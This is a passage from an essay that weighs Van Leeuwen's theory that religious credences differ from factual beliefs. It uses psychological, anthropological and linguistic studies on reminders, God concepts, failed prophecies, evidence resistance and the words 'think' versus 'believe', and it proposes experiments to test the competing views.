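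In Van Leeuwen's playground example, a child can have an idea in mind without acting on it. She remembers that the red block was a biscuit, but she won't hand it over once the game has ended. In his adult version, a man on a plane is daydreaming that he is a doctor when a voice over the loudspeaker asks for one. He stays in his seat, even though his daydream is vivid and relevant to the announcement.

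If religious credence works like this, a believer at the office could think "God is watching", clearly and without effort, and still fiddle her expenses. This is the main difference between the playground case and forgetting about the milk. The shopkeepers and churchgoers acted on a belief when something had just brought it to mind, and acted on it less when nothing had. Nobody checked whether God was on their minds the rest of the time, so their behaviour doesn't show that people can have a religious belief clearly in mind and not act on it.

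The child and the believer also differ in how they feel. The child doesn't feel bad about refusing to hand over the block, but a believer who cheats at work may feel guilty all afternoon. Van Leeuwen can say that we should expect guilt from an attitude that people build their identities around. If so, the credence still affects the believer's feelings at work, even if it doesn't stop her from cheating.

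### Reminders and temptation

People need reminders of plain facts too. Drivers who know that a motorway has speed cameras still slow down when they see the sign. Van Leeuwen himself cites a paper by Yilmaz and Bahçekapili (2016) whose title reports that "supernatural and secular monitors" promote cooperation only if they remind people of punishment. If thinking about the police and thinking about God affect people in the same way, the need for a reminder can't distinguish religious credence from factual belief.

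Religious reminders also seem to work outside places of worship. Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Incentives*, worked with an Islamic bank in Indonesia whose late-paying credit card customers all received an ordinary reminder. Two days before the end of a ten-day grace period, some of them also received a text message quoting an Islamic source, which said that people who can repay a debt and don't are committing an injustice. The message increased repayment, and presumably few customers were at prayer when they received it. But an atheist could agree that it is unjust not to pay one's debts, so the moral point alone may have persuaded the customers.

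Van Leeuwen's answer to evidence of this kind is that a religious reminder activates the religious setting. People may experience it this way. A text message from the bank, for example, can make a man ask himself what sort of Muslim he is. But if one sentence on a phone can create a religious setting, it is hard to say how being in the setting differs from having the idea in mind. The two-attitude view would then make the same predictions about reminders as the view that people just forget.

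Another possibility is that the believer remembers that God is watching but gives in to temptation anyway. Smokers who believe that cigarettes kill people go on smoking, and few philosophers conclude that their belief is something other than an ordinary factual belief. Divine punishment is easier to ignore than lung cancer, since it may be a lifetime away and many Christians expect forgiveness if they repent. Weakness of will explains why a person might do wrong with God in mind and why she might feel guilty about it. It doesn't explain why she would behave better on Sunday than on Monday, unless the temptation is weaker on Sunday or church strengthens her resolve.

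### The light in the refrigerator

Asking the believer at her desk whether she believes that God is watching wouldn't tell us which of these explanations is right. She would say yes, but her answer would show only that she believes it once someone has asked. She may have been relying on the belief all morning, or the question may have brought it to mind. On Van Leeuwen's view, the question may also have turned an ordinary Monday into an occasion for declaring her faith. He notes that religious people who know that someone is probing their beliefs often feel compelled to reassert them.

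The problem affects studies of behaviour too. Before the shopkeepers in Marrakech made their choices, they read a form asking them to join a study of how people decide to give to charity. Charity is an obligation in Islam, so the form may have reminded them of their religion even when the call to prayer wasn't sounding. If so, the experiment compared a strong reminder with a weak one.

Anthropologists have long tried to get around the problem by asking indirectly. *What happens after death* describes earlier research in which Vezo adults' statements about heredity differed significantly from the knowledge they used to predict whom a child would resemble. For religion, a researcher could ask a woman how likely someone is to get away with a theft, rather than whether God sees everything, and see whether God comes into her answer. This question is less likely to prompt a religious answer, but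 being questioned may still affect what she says, and she may take "get away with" to be about the police.

It would be better to watch what people do before asking them about it. Suppose researchers recruit people who said, in a long questionnaire some weeks earlier, that God sees everything and punishes dishonesty. Half the participants mark their own tests in a church hall and half in an office, and they all pay themselves for each correct answer. All of them know that an auditor will later check some of the papers. Beforehand, in what looks like a reading exercise, some read a sentence about God seeing everything, some read one about the auditor, and some read about neither. The researchers ask participants what was on their minds only after they have paid themselves.

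If people cheat less in the church hall, the explanations lead to different expectations about what the sentences will do:

| Why people cheat more in the office | Effect of the sentence about God in the office | Effect of the sentence about the auditor in the office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They hold the belief about God as a separate attitude, tied to religious settings | Much weaker than in the church hall | As strong as in the church hall |
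| The idea of God watching is hard to use there | Strong mainly for people who are slow to recall or understand it | Strong, because the idea is easy |
| God doesn't come to mind there | About as strong as in the church hall | About as strong as in the church hall |
| They remember but give in to temptation | Weak, especially when the payment is large | Also weak when the payment is large, if they mind the two penalties equally |

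The crucial comparison is between God and the auditor. If both sentences worked equally well in both places, Van Leeuwen could still say that the one about God had made the office a religious setting. He would have to say beforehand how much it takes to make a setting religious, or that reply could protect his view against any result. The researchers would also have to make sure that the two watchers were equally frightening, because a weak response to the sentence about God might only mean that the participants think God is merciful. An auditor can take the money back within days, while God may wait for decades and then forgive. The first questionnaire would therefore need to ask how likely and how bad people expect each punishment to be.

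## Do religious beliefs feed into other thinking?

People use beliefs to work things out as well as to decide what to do. Van Leeuwen argues that religious credences supply much less of the background for a person's other thinking than factual beliefs do. He calls this background role "cognitive governance". His evidence comes from an experiment with stories about God, a report about a Maya people, and a creationist who wrote a thesis on long-extinct reptiles.

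### God and the crossword puzzle

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996) played recordings of eight stories to university students. In one story, God is helping an angel with a crossword puzzle when a woman lost in a forest prays for help. He comforts her and shows her a path out, and he also helps the angel finish the puzzle. The story leaves open whether God put the puzzle aside while he helped the woman.

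The first three experiments involved 52 students aged 17 to 28, including Christians, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Baha'is, and many atheists or agnostics. In the main experiment, 18 students also filled in a questionnaire about God, answering as if he existed. All but one said God can do several mental activities at once. Of the 16 who answered a question about where God is, 12 said he is everywhere, and none said he is in one place at a time.

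After each story, the students heard statements and had about two seconds to say whether each had been in the story. Of the 66 statements, 22 implied that God had a human limitation, for example that he stopped helping the angel in order to help the woman. None of the 22 had been in the stories, but the students said "yes" to 61% of them. They answered 86% of the other statements correctly.

Van Leeuwen reports that people tended to remember God helping one person and then the other. This may be true, but Barrett and Keil give no separate figure for it. Their 61% figure also covers statements about God moving around, being in a particular place and needing to see or hear, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one property.

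Some of the statements hardly describe a limitation. In another story, a woman lost in a cave prays aloud and God moves a rock to reveal an exit. Students who agreed that "God heard the woman's prayer and helped her" got the answer wrong, because the story doesn't mention hearing. But many priests would say that God hears prayers. Doing one thing at a time isn't necessarily a limitation either, since a God who can do everything at once can still choose to act that way.

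The right answer to every statement about God was "no", so students who tended to say "yes" would have done badly however they thought of God. Barrett and Keil therefore asked 13 other students to retell four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings added something human-like about God, and only two added a detail that made him less human. One student wrote, "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds." The retellings are better evidence than the 61% because the students added these details unprompted.

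### Did the wording do it?

The students may have been responding to how Barrett and Keil wrote the stories. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays, and "though" God is answering another prayer far away, he frees the boy "before long". The historian of religion Westh (2011) points out in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* that "though" makes sense here only if answering a distant prayer could have delayed God, so a competent reader will picture a God who has to travel. One student said the story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time". This student seems to have been interpreting what the author meant rather than describing their own idea of God.

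Barrett and Keil had tried to rule this out. They gave some students the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer that can do many things at once and has sensors all over the Earth. These students made fewer mistakes but still accepted about half of the statements about Uncomp's limitations.

In a later experiment, students could read the stories at their own pace and keep them in front of them while they answered. Barrett and Keil scored their answers about the main character relative to how well they did on ordinary details:

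| Main character | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Superman | 46% |
| God, after an instruction to think of him as radically unlike a human | 56% |
| God | 62% |
| God, after rating whether he has various unlimited powers | 77% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings with those powers | 92% |

These students had no need to hurry, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation. They found it easier to apply the same powers to Mog than to God, even though most of them had just agreed that God has those powers. Barrett and Keil took this as strong evidence that the students themselves had brought a human-like God to the stories. Westh replies that the readers of the Mog stories could look back at a description of Mog, which is a stronger hint than a list of questions.

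Westh proposed repeating the experiment without the suggestive wording, and expected the effect to shrink but not vanish. Other research supports the prediction that some effect would remain. *Attributes of God* (2016) reports studies that asked people directly which human properties God could have, and they gave him psychological properties more often than bodily ones. In a review of the field, Heiphetz and Lane (2016) conclude that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but much less so in their implicit responses. People probably think of God as more human than their theology allows, though the 61% figure may well overstate this tendency.

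### The atheists' mistakes

In *Theological Correctness Part II* (2014), a Philosophy Talk blog post, Van Leeuwen argues that people who profess that God is everywhere typically hold this as a religious credence and not as a factual belief. He thinks this is partly why they don't use the idea when they follow a story. Instead, they rely on their intuitive beliefs about how persons behave.

But Barrett and Keil found no obvious difference between theists and nontheists. An atheist has only the factual knowledge that God is supposed to be everywhere, not a religious credence that he is, and this knowledge doesn't seem to have guided atheists any better than doctrine guided believers. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The results for Uncomp also suggest that factual knowledge can fail to guide people. Nobody revered Uncomp, and 14 of the 15 students had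 just got full marks in a quiz about it, yet some of them remembered it moving, which it can't do.

This is roughly what we would expect on Levy's one-attitude view. Levy holds that an idea on any subject can fail to provide background for a person's thinking, and when an idea is hard to think with, people will often use an easier one instead. Van Leeuwen himself mentions that even physics teachers get the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube wrong. Presumably they would also imagine the wrong path, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a reverent attitude to mechanics. The idea of someone who attends to everything at once is also hard to think with, unlike the idea that God is watching.

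Laura Maguire, a reader of the blog, asked why believers couldn't just have contradictory beliefs about God. Van Leeuwen answered that a person who notices a contradiction between two factual beliefs immediately loses one of them, whereas people keep contradictory ideas about God even after noticing. That would be a real difference, but this experiment doesn't show it, because the students didn't know they were distorting the stories and so had no contradiction to resolve.

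### Pork chops

The Itza', a Maya people of Guatemala, say that some humans turn into animals. Yet according to the anthropologist Scott Atran, whom Van Leeuwen cites, they eat meat without worrying that it used to be a person. Van Leeuwen argues that anyone who factually believed in these transformations would also factually believe that some animals are human, and would worry about eating meat.

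The first step of this argument is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Most people believe that some wild mushrooms are deadly, yet they eat supermarket mushrooms without worrying. The Itza' may likewise think that transformations are very rare, or that they happen only to sorcerers and not to a pig that a neighbour has raised from birth. Levy could add that if the idea is vague about who changes and when, it gives people no reason to suspect any particular pork chop.

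It would be more informative to ask about an animal that people did have reason to suspect, such as a strange-looking deer shot outside a reputed sorcerer's house. If the hunter's family happily ate it, and also said that the sorcerer turns into a deer, that would be much harder to explain on the one-attitude view.

### The mosasaur thesis

Marcus Ross believed that the Earth was less than 10,000 years old. He also earned a doctorate in geoscience at the University of Rhode Island with a thesis on mosasaurs, marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Van Leeuwen takes this as a clear example of religious credences that don't govern scientific hypotheses, since Ross couldn't have finished the thesis if they had.

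However, Ross could have held a factual belief that the Earth is young and adopted the standard dates just for his thesis, much as Bratman's builder adopts a pessimistic figure for his budget. People who temporarily suppose something set aside any beliefs that contradict it. Van Leeuwen accepts this about imagining. If Ross was supposing that the Earth is old, he would have set aside his belief that it is young, whether that belief was factual or religious.

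Van Leeuwen later added that a geologist who factually believed in a young Earth should expect this knowledge to lead to a breakthrough. That is a better argument, because ambitious scientists don't usually ignore what they take to be a huge error in their field. But a doctoral student also has to satisfy his examiners and may doubt that he could persuade them, so what he wrote for them is weak evidence of what he thought about the rocks.

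### Creationists who reject geology

A creationist who reads Genesis as history may conclude that scientists can't date rocks reliably, that Noah's flood laid down the fossils, and that her son's textbook is wrong. Her religion seems to supply background for her thinking about geology, which Van Leeuwen says religious credences don't do. On the one-attitude view, there is a simple explanation, which is that she believes Genesis and is drawing conclusions from it.

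Van Leeuwen replies that her conclusions are credences too. She may have felt that geology challenged her identity and formed new credences in response. His theory allows one credence to support another, so she can reason from Genesis to conclusions about fossils, as long as those conclusions aren't factual beliefs.

This reply would be untestable if a conclusion counted as a credence just because it came from a religious belief, since no observation could then show a religious belief leading to a factual one. Van Leeuwen avoids this by predicting that the believer's rejection of geology will lack the marks of factual belief. To test this prediction, researchers would have to examine the rejection itself and ignore where it came from.

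They could, for instance, invite her to bet money in private on whether two laboratories will get the same date for a rock when their methods rely on different elements. If she thinks that dating methods don't work, she should bet that the results will differ. Suppose she does, that she also expects the methods to disagree when she helps her son make up a story about explorers on another planet, and that she starts to have doubts after losing a few bets. Her rejection of geology would then look like a factual belief on all three counts.

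If she bet that the results would agree, that would be some support for Van Leeuwen. It wouldn't be decisive, because she might think both methods make the same mistake. Researchers would need to ask her whether she thinks so, preferably after she placed the bet.

A single creationist who bet against the laboratories wouldn't refute Van Leeuwen either. He thinks many religious beliefs, perhaps most, are credences, but he doesn't think all of them are, so he could say this woman had factually believed Genesis all along. But if most creationists bet as she did, he would have to accept that their religion feeds into their factual beliefs, and creationism would no longer be an example of religious credence.

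### Witches and viruses

In South Africa, where both clinics and traditional healers are widely available, the psychologists Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman (2008) told people stories about someone with AIDS and asked them to accept or reject various explanations. The study had 366 respondents (University of Texas at Austin, *People Merge Supernatural and Scientific Beliefs When Reasoning With the Unknown*, 2012). Medical Xpress (2012) reports that people of all ages accepted biological explanations for at least one event, and that all the adults also accepted supernatural ones such as witchcraft.

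The adults related the two in different ways. About a quarter (26%) said that either biology or witchcraft could cause the illness. Another type of answer, which 38% gave, put them side by side, as in the statement that witchcraft and unprotected sex caused AIDS. *Interdisciplinary and cross cultural perspectives on explanatory coexistence* calls this loose kind of combination synthetic thinking. And 57% joined them into one story, for example by saying that a witch "can put an HIV-infected person in your path". (The percentages add up to more than 100, presumably because some people gave more than one type of answer.)

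In the last type of answer, the virus explains how the person fell ill and the witch explains why it happened to that person. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had noticed the same distinction among the Azande of central Africa. They knew that termites could make a granary collapse, and they used witchcraft to explain why it collapsed when particular people were sitting under it. *The coexistence problem* (2011) describes his view that supernatural explanations commonly answer questions that scientific ones don't, so the two needn't compete.

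On the one-attitude view, this is just people combining two beliefs about the same event. Van Leeuwen can explain much of it too. In his theory, factual beliefs supply the background for other attitudes, so people can use what they know about infection to work out how a witch would harm someone. He would have more trouble explaining influence in the other direction. For example, a man might decide that condoms are no use to anyone a witch has singled out, and stop using them. People's explanations of others' illnesses can't show whether anyone reasons this way about their own.

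Van Leeuwen could also say that ideas about witches aren't religious credences, because people fear witches and don't revere them. That is reasonable, but it would cast doubt on his own example of the Itza' idea of people turning into animals. Nothing in his account suggests that the Itza' revere this idea or think that acting on it makes anyone virtuous.

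## Do religious beliefs give way to evidence?

In 1999, many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, because older programs stored the year as two digits and might read "00" as 1900. Very little went wrong, and people stopped worrying. But groups that predict the world will end on a particular day often continue after that day passes. Van Leeuwen argues from this contrast that people's belief about Y2K was a factual belief, since contrary evidence ended it whether they liked it or not. He thinks that members of doomsday groups hold religious credences.

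The contrast between Y2K and failed doomsday prophecies is not clear-cut. When the predicted Y2K disaster didn't happen in January 2000, people gave up the prediction but went on believing that old programs handled dates badly. Many programmers still say that the danger was real and that their repairs prevented it. Doomsday groups also seldom keep a prediction once the world has plainly failed to end, but they keep other beliefs, such as that their leader receives messages from God. To compare the two cases fairly, we have to consider both the prediction and the beliefs behind it.

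### The flood that didn't come

The most famous study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers.

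No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, members who had avoided publicity now contacted the newspapers and tried harder than ever to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, arguing that people who have given up a great deal for a belief find it painful to see it fail and can reassure themselves by persuading others.

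Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines from the 1950s. He concluded that its central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been looking for converts for months before the flood was due. In September 1954, a magazine printed an announcement from Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, though the psychologists wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received it had published it.

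The researchers also helped keep the belief alive. Riecken had claimed to belong to two spiritual brotherhoods, and Martin had told him that he was "the favorite son of the Most God". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why and walked out, leaving her in tears. Outside, he asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and couldn't afford to doubt. Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken went back in and announced that his own doubts were gone.

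The group soon broke up. In 1955, Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on receiving messages for decades and gained new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly, none of these volumes defends the prophecy.

Kelly treats her remark to the editor as a recantation, which seems generous, since she said only that she had never really expected it, not that she had been wrong. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps the saucers had lifted the group's spirits, which turns the failed prediction into a success that nobody can check. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly replies in his paper that belief in UFOs doesn't count, because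 the flood's failure to arrive tested only Martin's prophecy. Festinger and his colleagues didn't think that the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, should have given up Christianity when he didn't.

The example therefore doesn't show that people become surer of a prophecy when it fails. Martin's followers seem to have given up the flood prophecy within weeks, much as people gave up their fears about Y2K. But Martin and the Laugheads went on trusting messages from space, which is harder to explain as factual belief. The messages had just been badly wrong, and we normally trust a source less after that. In May 1955, the Laugheads waited for another saucer, which a different medium had predicted. They may have blamed the way Martin received the messages rather than the messages themselves, or they may have held their trust in a way that no failed prediction could affect.

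### Who stays and who leaves

Later researchers mostly failed to find the burst of recruiting Festinger described. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) goes further and argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group. He thinks other scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find and study. One influential review listed five groups as survivors. According to Kelly, two fell apart immediately, a third lost many of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

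He also found that groups do better when they base a prophecy on the Bible than when they base it on a leader's own revelations. We would expect this if members were responding to evidence. If someone miscalculates a date from the Book of Revelation, his followers can blame his arithmetic and keep their trust in the Bible. When a leader's private revelation fails, his followers have no other source to trust.

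However, we can infer little about a group's individual members from its survival. On 29 April 1980, members of a small Baha'i sect went into fallout shelters, expecting a nuclear war to kill a third of the world's population within an hour. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues describe this as the first of a long series of failed predictions between 1980 and 1995. The sect survived, but an earlier study found that the first failure had reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. The members who remained for researchers to interview were probably those least affected by the failure. Members of a group that breaks up, meanwhile, may go on believing. Martin left the Chicago area partly because she feared the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital.

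QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a defence of dissonance theory co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, describes an experiment that Batson published in 1975. Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true expressed a stronger belief in his divinity than they had before reading it.

Batson's study supports Van Leeuwen better than the flood does. Someone who accepts a report that her train is cancelled doesn't become more confident that it is coming. But Batson measured what people said about their faith just after he had challenged it, and Van Leeuwen himself holds that a challenge makes religious people reassert their beliefs. They may have become surer, or they may have wanted to show their loyalty. Readers also decided for themselves whether to accept the article, so those who accepted it may have differed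 from the others in ways that affected their later answers.

### The ancestors who didn't return

In Papua New Guinea, a group broke away from a religious movement called the Pomio Kivung and repeatedly held elaborate rituals, expecting them to bring back the ancestors. When the ancestors didn't return, the group disbanded and its members rejoined the main movement. Van Leeuwen, who takes the case from the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, grants that these people seem to have given up a religious belief because of the evidence.

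He points out that the group's members were also under practical pressure, including hunger, so the evidence may not have been what ended the group. Even if it was, he thinks the case helps explain why religious attitudes generally resist evidence. Attitudes that yield to evidence die out, as this one did, and the resistant ones remain.

This explanation is reasonable, but it raises a problem for his theory. If evidence eliminates vulnerable religious beliefs, people must often hold such beliefs already. This process also doesn't require a second attitude, since a belief can survive simply because nobody can check it. Members of the main Kivung movement also look forward to the ancestors' return, but the movement doesn't depend on its happening on a particular night. They could hold an ordinary belief that nothing has yet refuted.

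Researchers could test Van Leeuwen's explanation by following many new movements from the beginning. They would record what each group believes, how easily its members could discover that they were wrong, and which beliefs survive. If nearly all the surviving beliefs are ones that nobody can check, their content is enough to explain why they last. Van Leeuwen would have a stronger case if members kept many beliefs after seeing and understanding a refutation. The researchers would also need to ask people who leave what they still believe, because a hungry man may stop performing a ritual while still expecting his ancestors to arrive.

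Without a study like this, the explanation is hard to test, because either outcome could fit Van Leeuwen's theory. He can count a belief that persists as a credence, and treat one that people abandon as an illustration of why credences persist.

### Losing faith in the guru

Sauvayre (2011), in *Le changement de croyances extrêmes*, studied how people leave fringe religious movements. According to Van Leeuwen, she found that in 71% of cases a conflict of values triggered the last stage of doubt before the person left. A follower might conclude, for example, that the guru had behaved immorally. Van Leeuwen argues that the guru's behavior has no bearing on whether the doctrines are true, and that the followers therefore can't have held them because of evidence.

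A guru's behaviour can be evidence about his doctrines. A woman who finds out that her accountant has been stealing from her stops trusting his figures, even if she hasn't found a mistake in them. If followers believe that reincarnation is real because the guru says he remembers his past lives, then catching him in a lie gives them a good reason to doubt it. His cruelty may be evidence against his teaching too, if he has taught them that his method makes people kind.

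The 71% figure also covers only the last stage of doubt. A follower might have noticed for years that the guru's predictions failed, then left when he mistreated a friend. A conflict of values would have triggered her departure, but the failed predictions would already have contributed much to her doubt.

Other parts of Sauvayre's research fit Van Leeuwen's view better. *La dissonance cognitive* (2016), an article from the French anti-cult association UNADFI, reports her view that factual refutation and scientific proof are not enough to end a belief about something like life after death. But *Croire à l'incroyable* (2022), UNADFI's note on her later book, says that she assumes believers have good reasons for their implausible beliefs and asks how a person can rationally come to hold them. Comparing departures after different discoveries would help test whether followers give up a doctrine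 because they no longer consider the guru a reliable source. If they gave it up as readily over an affair that he had never hidden or condemned as over proof that he had invented his visions, his reliability could hardly be the explanation.

### The Thinker

An early study by the psychologists Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan (2012) linked analytic thinking to weaker religious belief. In one of their experiments, 57 students looked at a picture of either Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower and then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The students who saw *The Thinker* rated it about 41 on average, compared with about 62 for the others.

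Van Leeuwen calls this "analytic deactivation" and argues that the content of religious beliefs can't explain it, because people can think analytically about ghosts and gods. Anyone can solve a maths problem about ghosts, for example. He concludes that people usually hold religious credences in a non-analytical frame of mind, and that analysis returns them to their factual beliefs.

The effect probably isn't real. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with more than 900 people and found little or no difference between the two pictures. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated it along with 20 other social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen of the 21 original findings held up, but this one didn't. Neither team repeated the other experiments in the 2012 paper, which used scrambled sentences and a hard-to-read font. But those prompts were as indirect as the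 statue, and without independent support, their results are a weak basis for a theory of belief.

These failures don't affect a separate finding that people who are more inclined to think analytically tend to be less religious, at least in some countries. Researchers measure people's thinking style with puzzles, without trying to change it, and compare the scores with their religious views. For example, a puzzle might describe Paul, who sounds like a typical doctor but belongs to a group of 995 nurses and five doctors. Some people say that Paul is a doctor without noticing that the description conflicts with the numbers. Pennycook and colleagues (2012) found that people who are less inclined to notice such conflicts are more likely to profess religious views.

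Van Leeuwen infers that religious people hold their credences in a frame of mind where evidence isn't what matters. However, the finding compares different people, while his theory is about two attitudes within one person. Someone who overlooks the numbers ends up with an ordinary mistaken belief about Paul's job. If the same habit makes people more likely to be religious, they may acquire religious beliefs the way they acquire ordinary mistakes. Believers who notice such conflicts in a railway timetable but not in their church's teaching would be better evidence for his theory.

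### What people count as a good reason

A few studies come closer to this comparison by asking the same people about both religion and science. McPhetres and Zuckerman (2017) found that religious people asked for less evidence for a religious claim, such as that prayer heals, than for a scientific one, such as that a medicine works. On the two-attitude view, they hold religious claims to a different standard. On the one-attitude view, they may just have found the religious claim more plausible already, and anyone needs less evidence for a claim that seems likely.

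Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo (2020) dealt with this problem by comparing scientific and religious claims that people held with similar confidence. They asked about "why" questions, such as why the Earth has a magnetic field or why there is an afterlife. People thought the scientific questions called for an explanation more than the religious ones did, and they were more willing to accept "it's a mystery" as an answer to the religious ones. The difference remained when confidence was similar, so confidence alone doesn't explain it.

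But non-believers also thought that mystery was a better answer in religion than in science, and they have no religious credence that could explain this. They probably know that many religions describe God as beyond human understanding, so "it's a mystery" is close to what the doctrine implies, whereas scientists are expected to explain things like magnetism.

The most informative of these studies is *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, by Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), which had 707 participants. People's main reasons for believing in both religion and science were evidence and whether a belief made sense of things. This counts against the idea that evidence is irrelevant to religious belief. But people were readier to also give other reasons for their religious beliefs, such as that a belief encourages good behaviour, that their loved ones share it, or that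 it feels true in their heart. Their religious beliefs were more important to them personally, and less open to revision, than scientific beliefs they held just as confidently.

Metz and her colleagues also found that when people rejected the scientific consensus on topics such as vaccines or climate change, their beliefs often had a profile like that of religious belief, while the belief that there is no God looked more like beliefs about science. This is good evidence that subject matter alone doesn't explain the differences. It fits Van Leeuwen's claim that people can take either attitude to the same subject, but it also fits Levy's claim that ordinary beliefs resist evidence when people have reasons to protect them.

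These studies rely on the reasons people report, which may not be their actual reasons. In Davidson's example, James could sincerely say that he goes to church because God wants him there, when he really goes to please his mother. Similarly, a woman who says she believes in heaven because it feels true might still lose the belief if she read a convincing argument against it. To find out, researchers would have to give people contrary evidence as well as ask them how they would respond to it.

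### Stubborn beliefs about other things

People also cling to beliefs that have nothing to do with religion. Levy mentions the man who insists that his wife is faithful despite compelling evidence to the contrary. His belief is about an ordinary matter, and he would probably see the truth at once if the evidence were about another couple.

The evidence from politics is more systematic. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People rated arguments for their own side as stronger and put more effort into finding fault with opposing arguments. Taber and Lodge think people want to reach accurate conclusions but also want to defend the ones they already have. People can therefore resist evidence against a belief even though they care about the truth.

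Van Leeuwen can reply that many political beliefs are also a kind of credence, since he thinks people can make anything sacred. That may be right, but resistance to evidence alone can't show it, because the question is whether resistance is a sign of a second attitude or whether ordinary beliefs also resist evidence under pressure.

Scientists, too, may hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence. In a comment on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post about Kelly's paper, a reader jokingly observes that Festinger and his colleagues behaved as their own theory predicts. When the group they were studying didn't behave as expected, the researchers promoted their theory vigorously. But the comparison holds only if they believed the theory. If Kelly is right that they knowingly misdescribed what had happened, their conduct may be better evidence of ambition than of belief.

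Szocik and Sommer pointed out that religious claims are also often hard to check. A woman who believes in the Trinity for fifty years may never meet any evidence that clearly counts against it. Prophecies that set a date are an exception, and followers often leave when the date passes and the prophecy has failed.

Testimony can make it reasonable to keep a belief despite contrary evidence, as Levy argued when he compared priests with experts. A trusted source can also give someone a reason to discount evidence before it appears. Suppose a woman's pastor has warned her that newspapers will print attacks on her faith. When an attack appears, it gives her no reason to change her mind, because she thinks newspapers would print it whether or not her faith was true.

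Levy doesn't think testimony explains every case. People who think the risks of a COVID vaccine outweigh its benefits can cite a minority of genuine experts, but nobody they could reasonably regard as an expert says that the vaccine contains microchips. Testimony also can't explain Batson's result, because those readers had accepted that the article was true. They seem to have been defending something, which the one-attitude view counts as an ordinary belief and the two-attitude view does not.

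Research on capital punishment suggests a way to test whether religious beliefs give way to evidence. In *When Beliefs Yield*, Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues argue that a supporter of the death penalty may cling to the belief that it deters crime because this belief reinforces his identity as a conservative, so evidence against it threatens his sense of who he is. They found that people were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment if they had first affirmed another source of self-worth, for example by writing about a value that mattered to them.

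Researchers could try the same thing with a religious claim that people can check. Suppose the members of a parish believe that a statue in their church weeps, and a plumber finds a leaking pipe behind its head. Half of them first write about something else they value, such as their families, and then everyone reads the plumber's report. If those who did the writing are much more likely than the others to stop believing in the miracle, they probably held an ordinary belief and had been protecting it. If the exercise makes no difference to that belief but does change the same people's minds about capital punishment, that would support Van Leeuwen's view. The researchers would also have to ask whether the parishioners trust the plumber, and whether they think God might work through a leaking pipe.

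## What ordinary speech and judgement show

To many English speakers, "Shaun thinks that Jesus is Lord" sounds slightly odd, and "Shaun believes" sounds better. Westra drew on this habit when he proposed that people keep track of symbolic beliefs separately. Van Leeuwen and several psychologists have studied the habit more closely. If speakers describe religious and factual beliefs differently, they may have noticed a real difference between the two.

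### "Think" and "believe" in American English

Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen (2021), in *Does “Think” Mean the Same Thing as “Believe”?*, first compared the words that follow "believe that" and "think that" in a collection of more than 520 million words of American speech, fiction, journalism and academic writing. "God" appears in the four words after "believe that" between seven and eight times as often as chance would predict, but only about 1.2 times as often after "think that". Although Americans use forms of "think" six times as often as forms of "believe", a form of "believe" came shortly before "that God is" 47 times, and a form of "think" only 13 times.

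These counts can't show whether people prefer "think" for facts, because facts can be about anything and so have no typical vocabulary. Heiphetz and her colleagues therefore asked 75 American adults to complete 30 sentences with either "think" or "believe". Half the sentences were religious, such as "Zane _____ that Jesus turned water into wine". The rest were about well-known facts, obscure facts or everyday life. People chose "believe" for 89% of the religious sentences and 18% of the factual ones, a difference of about two and a half standard deviations.

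People didn't use "believe" more for the claim that cassiterite is the chief source of tin than for the more widely accepted claim that George Washington was the first US president. This suggests that they don't use "believe" simply because a claim is doubtful or not widely accepted.

Another 80 people completed the same sentences with any word they liked. They wrote a form of "believe" in 51% of the religious sentences and 8% of the factual ones. Judging by the figures, they wrote "think" about equally often in both, roughly 15% of the time. For facts, they mostly used other verbs, especially "know", which appeared in 28% of the factual sentences and 5% of the religious ones. So when people could choose freely, the contrast was more between believing and knowing than between believing and thinking. This result is harder to interpret, because saying that Zane *knows* that Jesus turned water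 into wine implies that it happened. A participant who doubts the miracle will avoid the word, whatever Zane's state of mind is.

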